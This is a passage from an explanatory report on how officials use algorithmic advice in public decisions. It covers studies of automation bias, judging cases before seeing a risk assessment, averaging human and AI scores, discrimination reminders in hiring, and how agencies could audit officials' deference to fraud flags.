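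The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told airline-type "glass-cockpit" pilots that they would have to account for their performance in a simulator, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable performed better, whatever the experimenters had told them. That is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives at work, so an experimenter's demand may add little. The same could be true of judges and child protection workers.

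Accountability can also push people towards the advice. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) describes ethicists' worry that officials will over-rely on an algorithm if they fear punishment for departing from it. Allegheny County required approval only for overrides of its "mandatory" label. An agency that wants officials to think about every recommendation could instead ask them to justify a random sample of acceptances as well as overrides.

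In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat planned to repeat their teacher-contract experiment and make randomly chosen participants accountable for their choice, to test whether accountability reduces selective adherence. They do not appear to have published the results, and in 2024 they still listed accountability among the remedies that researchers should test.

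If accountability halved the surname gap among Dutch citizens, a study would need more than 30,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The civil servants showed no bias against the teacher with the Moroccan surname, so accountability had none to reduce.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. It displays its assessment first, and the official then clicks a button to confirm or modify it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) suspected that this order makes the assessment an anchor, meaning that people adjust too little from it. They tested whether asking people for their own judgement first helps.

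Their participants were 150 Spanish adults recruited online, not officials. Each read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictional AI system agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half of the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's assessment. The others confirmed or modified the assessment first and then gave their own judgement. These are the results for the third case:

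| | Judged first | Saw the AI's assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement was correct | 66% (49 of 74) | 37% (28 of 76) |
| Correct when confirming or modifying the assessment | 43% (32 of 74) | 34% (26 of 76) |
| Accepted the wrong assessment | 14% (10 of 74) | 20% (15 of 76) |

The first row shows how much harm wrong advice does, because the people who judged first had not yet seen the advice. The second row is the relevant one for an agency considering the new procedure, and its nine-point difference could easily be chance (p = .256). Of the 49 people who had first judged the case correctly, at least 17 abandoned their answer after seeing the AI's.

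Of the 92 people in both groups who were wrong when they confirmed or modified the AI's assessment, 25 had accepted it and the other 67 had chosen "medium". Wrong advice mostly made people unsure, and counting only acceptances would not have shown this.

Correct advice from the AI improved people's judgments. In the first two cases, 63% of those who had seen its assessment judged both defendants correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not. The second group judged first and had not yet seen the correct assessment, so their lower score is not evidence that judging first makes final decisions worse.

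In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues asked 260 Spanish speakers to rate the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases with clearer evidence. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average rating was 28 among people who had seen the AI's assessment and 18 among those who had not. Wrong advice therefore has some influence even when the right answer is fairly obvious.

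Agudo and colleagues also cite two experiments in which deciding before seeing the algorithm's answer had better results. Green and Chen found that people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise theirs. In the other experiment, people identifying the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal were less likely to follow an AI's mistakes if they had answered first.

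It is unknown whether officials would benefit from judging before they see the advice. Agudo and colleagues defend their use of lay people by citing research in which professionals behaved similarly, but Dutch civil servants and West Point cadets responded differently from members of the public. The American lawyers and police officers in Kennedy and colleagues' experiment and the retired Dutch officers in Mehrotra and colleagues' made their own estimates before seeing the advice. Because everyone in those experiments judged first, the results cannot show whether the order mattered.

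The procedure could conceivably make selective adherence to a prior view worse, because an official who has entered a judgement may feel committed to it and reject good advice along with bad. This was not the main problem for Agudo and colleagues' participants, who gave up their first answers too easily, but a police officer with 20 years' experience might be less willing to change an answer.

### Averaging two judgements

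Once an official has recorded an independent judgement, the agency can combine it with the system's by a fixed rule, such as taking the average, instead of asking the official for a second judgement. Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Ensembles*, call this an ensemble and argue that it can be useful even when neither the human nor the AI is clearly more accurate.

Suppose a manager would give two job candidates 60 points each, and an AI gives them 40 each. Averaging the manager's and the AI's scores gives both candidates 50. If the manager instead reviews the AI's scores, the manager can choose how far to move towards each one. A manager who finds the low score more believable for the candidate with a foreign name might move three-quarters of the way to the AI's score for that candidate, to 45, and a quarter of the way for the other, to 55. The candidates end up ten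 points apart, although the manager and the AI had each rated them equally.

A fixed average rules out this kind of selective adherence because nobody decides how much weight the AI's score deserves in a particular case. It also prevents the manager from deferring to the AI, provided that the manager has not seen its score. But it does nothing about prejudice that is already in either score:

bias of the combined score = AI's weight × AI's bias + human's weight × human's bias

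If managers mark minority candidates down by six points and the AI marks them down by two, averaging the two scores equally marks them down by four. That is fairer than the managers alone but less fair than the AI alone. The average can be fairer than both only if the managers and the AI are biased in opposite directions.

Keppeler, Borchert and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making*, looked for this effect in public hiring. Their first study compared how public managers and an AI assessed the profiles of 695 real job candidates, taking account of gender and ethnicity. They report that combining the assessments "may alleviate ethnic biases". Their 2024 preprint gave the number of candidates as 2,000, and that figure still circulates. The journal published a correction in September 2025, which is worth checking before using the estimates.

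Keppeler and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so it supports testing the method on new candidates more than adopting it. Reducing ethnic bias is also different from reducing selective adherence. The managers and the AI assessed candidates separately, so the first study could not show how managers respond to the AI's advice.

Giving two sources equal weight makes sense only if they are about equally good. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) had GPT-4 screen applicants for teaching jobs. Fully automating the process raised hiring success by about 11 percentage points, or 73%. Where an AI is that much better at a task, averaging its scores with a weaker judge's could lose some of the gain.

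Averaging is also hard to reconcile with laws on human oversight. The AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to override the output, but a manager whose rating counts for half of the final score cannot reject the system's half. If the agency lets managers change the average, they can again accept or reject the system's scores according to the candidate's name.

### Does a reminder about discrimination help if the AI is biased?

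In Keppeler and colleagues' second study, a survey experiment, 538 public managers each made four decisions using advice from an AI and from a human. On average they gave the two equal weight, which resembles the lack of a source effect among Dutch citizens. The researchers also reminded some managers that discrimination in hiring is unlawful. According to the preprint, these managers put AI advice ahead of human advice, but the published abstract reports only that they "may even" have done so.

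The reminder may work by making managers think about human prejudice. University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters became less concerned about discrimination by AI. The questions were about public-sector hiring, as in Keppeler and colleagues' study.

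That is a problem because greater trust in AI reduces discrimination only if the AI is less biased than the human adviser. Suppose the human adviser marks minority candidates down by two points and the AI by eight. A manager who gives them equal weight marks these candidates down by five points. If a reminder raises the AI's weight to 70%, the penalty grows to 6.2 points. If the two biases were swapped, the same reminder would reduce the penalty from five points to 3.8.

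*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of finding candidates on a Danish job portal. Recruiters who searched the CVs themselves produced lists that were fairer to both genders than the AI's, and the more the recruiters deliberated, the fairer their lists were.

People also do not reliably notice when an AI is more biased than they are. In an experiment described by the University of Washington (2025), 528 people chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs, with recommendations from simulated language models. They tended to mirror the models' racial bias, and when that bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations.

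A manager who wants to obey the law could therefore discriminate more after a reminder to obey it. Before using such reminders, an agency should measure the bias of its system and of its current advisers, and tell managers the results. Keppeler and colleagues measured which adviser the managers preferred, so a useful next experiment would give managers a biased AI and test whether the reminder still moves them towards it.

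### What would an agency have to record?

Spanish officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, according to research cited by Agudo and colleagues. Only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. A high-risk label can be useful even if most prisoners who receive it never reoffend, as long as the group reoffends more often than other prisoners, so these figures don't by themselves show severe automation bias. As with VioGén, nobody knows what the officials would have decided without the system, because the two buttons don't record it.

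In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) argues that American agencies should audit how fraud examiners use an AI's scores, as well as the scores' accuracy. The first step is to break down override rates by type of case, since a single rate would hide differences like the one between the Dane County judge's rates for cash bail and signature bonds. A breakdown by the claimant's group is harder to interpret.

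Suppose two benefit agencies each receive 1,000 fraud flags about majority claimants and 1,000 about minority claimants. Officials record their own view before they see each flag, and those who already suspected fraud always accept the flag. Both agencies have the same results for majority claimants.

| | Majority claimants, both agencies | Minority claimants, agency A | Minority claimants, agency B |
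|---|---|---|---|
| Official first thought the claim was valid | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Official then gave in to the flag | 300 (50%) | 400 (67%) | 200 (50%) |
| Official overrode the flag | 300 | 200 | 200 |

In both agencies, officials override 30% of flags about majority claimants and 20% of flags about minority claimants. In agency A, officials defer to the flag more readily when the claimant belongs to a minority, a pattern consistent with selective adherence to a stereotype. In agency B, officials defer equally often for both groups but are more suspicious of minority claimants before they see any flag. That suspicion could come from prejudice or from a real difference between the files, but it does not come from how officials use the advice. An agency that records only final decisions cannot tell these situations apart.

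Even agency A's figures would not show whether officials were biased, because if its flags were more reliable for minority claimants, officials would be right to defer to them more often. To check this, the agency would need a separate team to investigate a random sample of claims without seeing the flags and record which were valid. It should also compare decisions by the same official, because in Kentucky most of the racial gap came from differences between judges.

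For these comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between officials giving in 50% and 60% of the time, each group needs about 390 flags that officials initially disagreed with. If officials disagree with one flag in five, each group needs nearly 2,000 flags in total, which could take a small municipality years to collect.

The software would also have to hide the flag until the official has entered their own judgment, or busy staff will copy it. Someone would have to record claimants' ethnicity, which European law treats as especially sensitive. An independent auditor could hold that information so that the officials deciding the claims never see it.

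An agency could get a quicker answer by adding invented files that contain known errors to the ordinary workload and varying only the claimant's name. Officials would not know which files were tests, so they would have less reason than the Dutch civil servants did to give the answer that looks best. Staff might resent the tests, and each one would take time away from a real claimant. But the agency would learn whether its reviewers catch errors, and whether they catch them equally often for everyone, without waiting for a software fault like Allegheny's.
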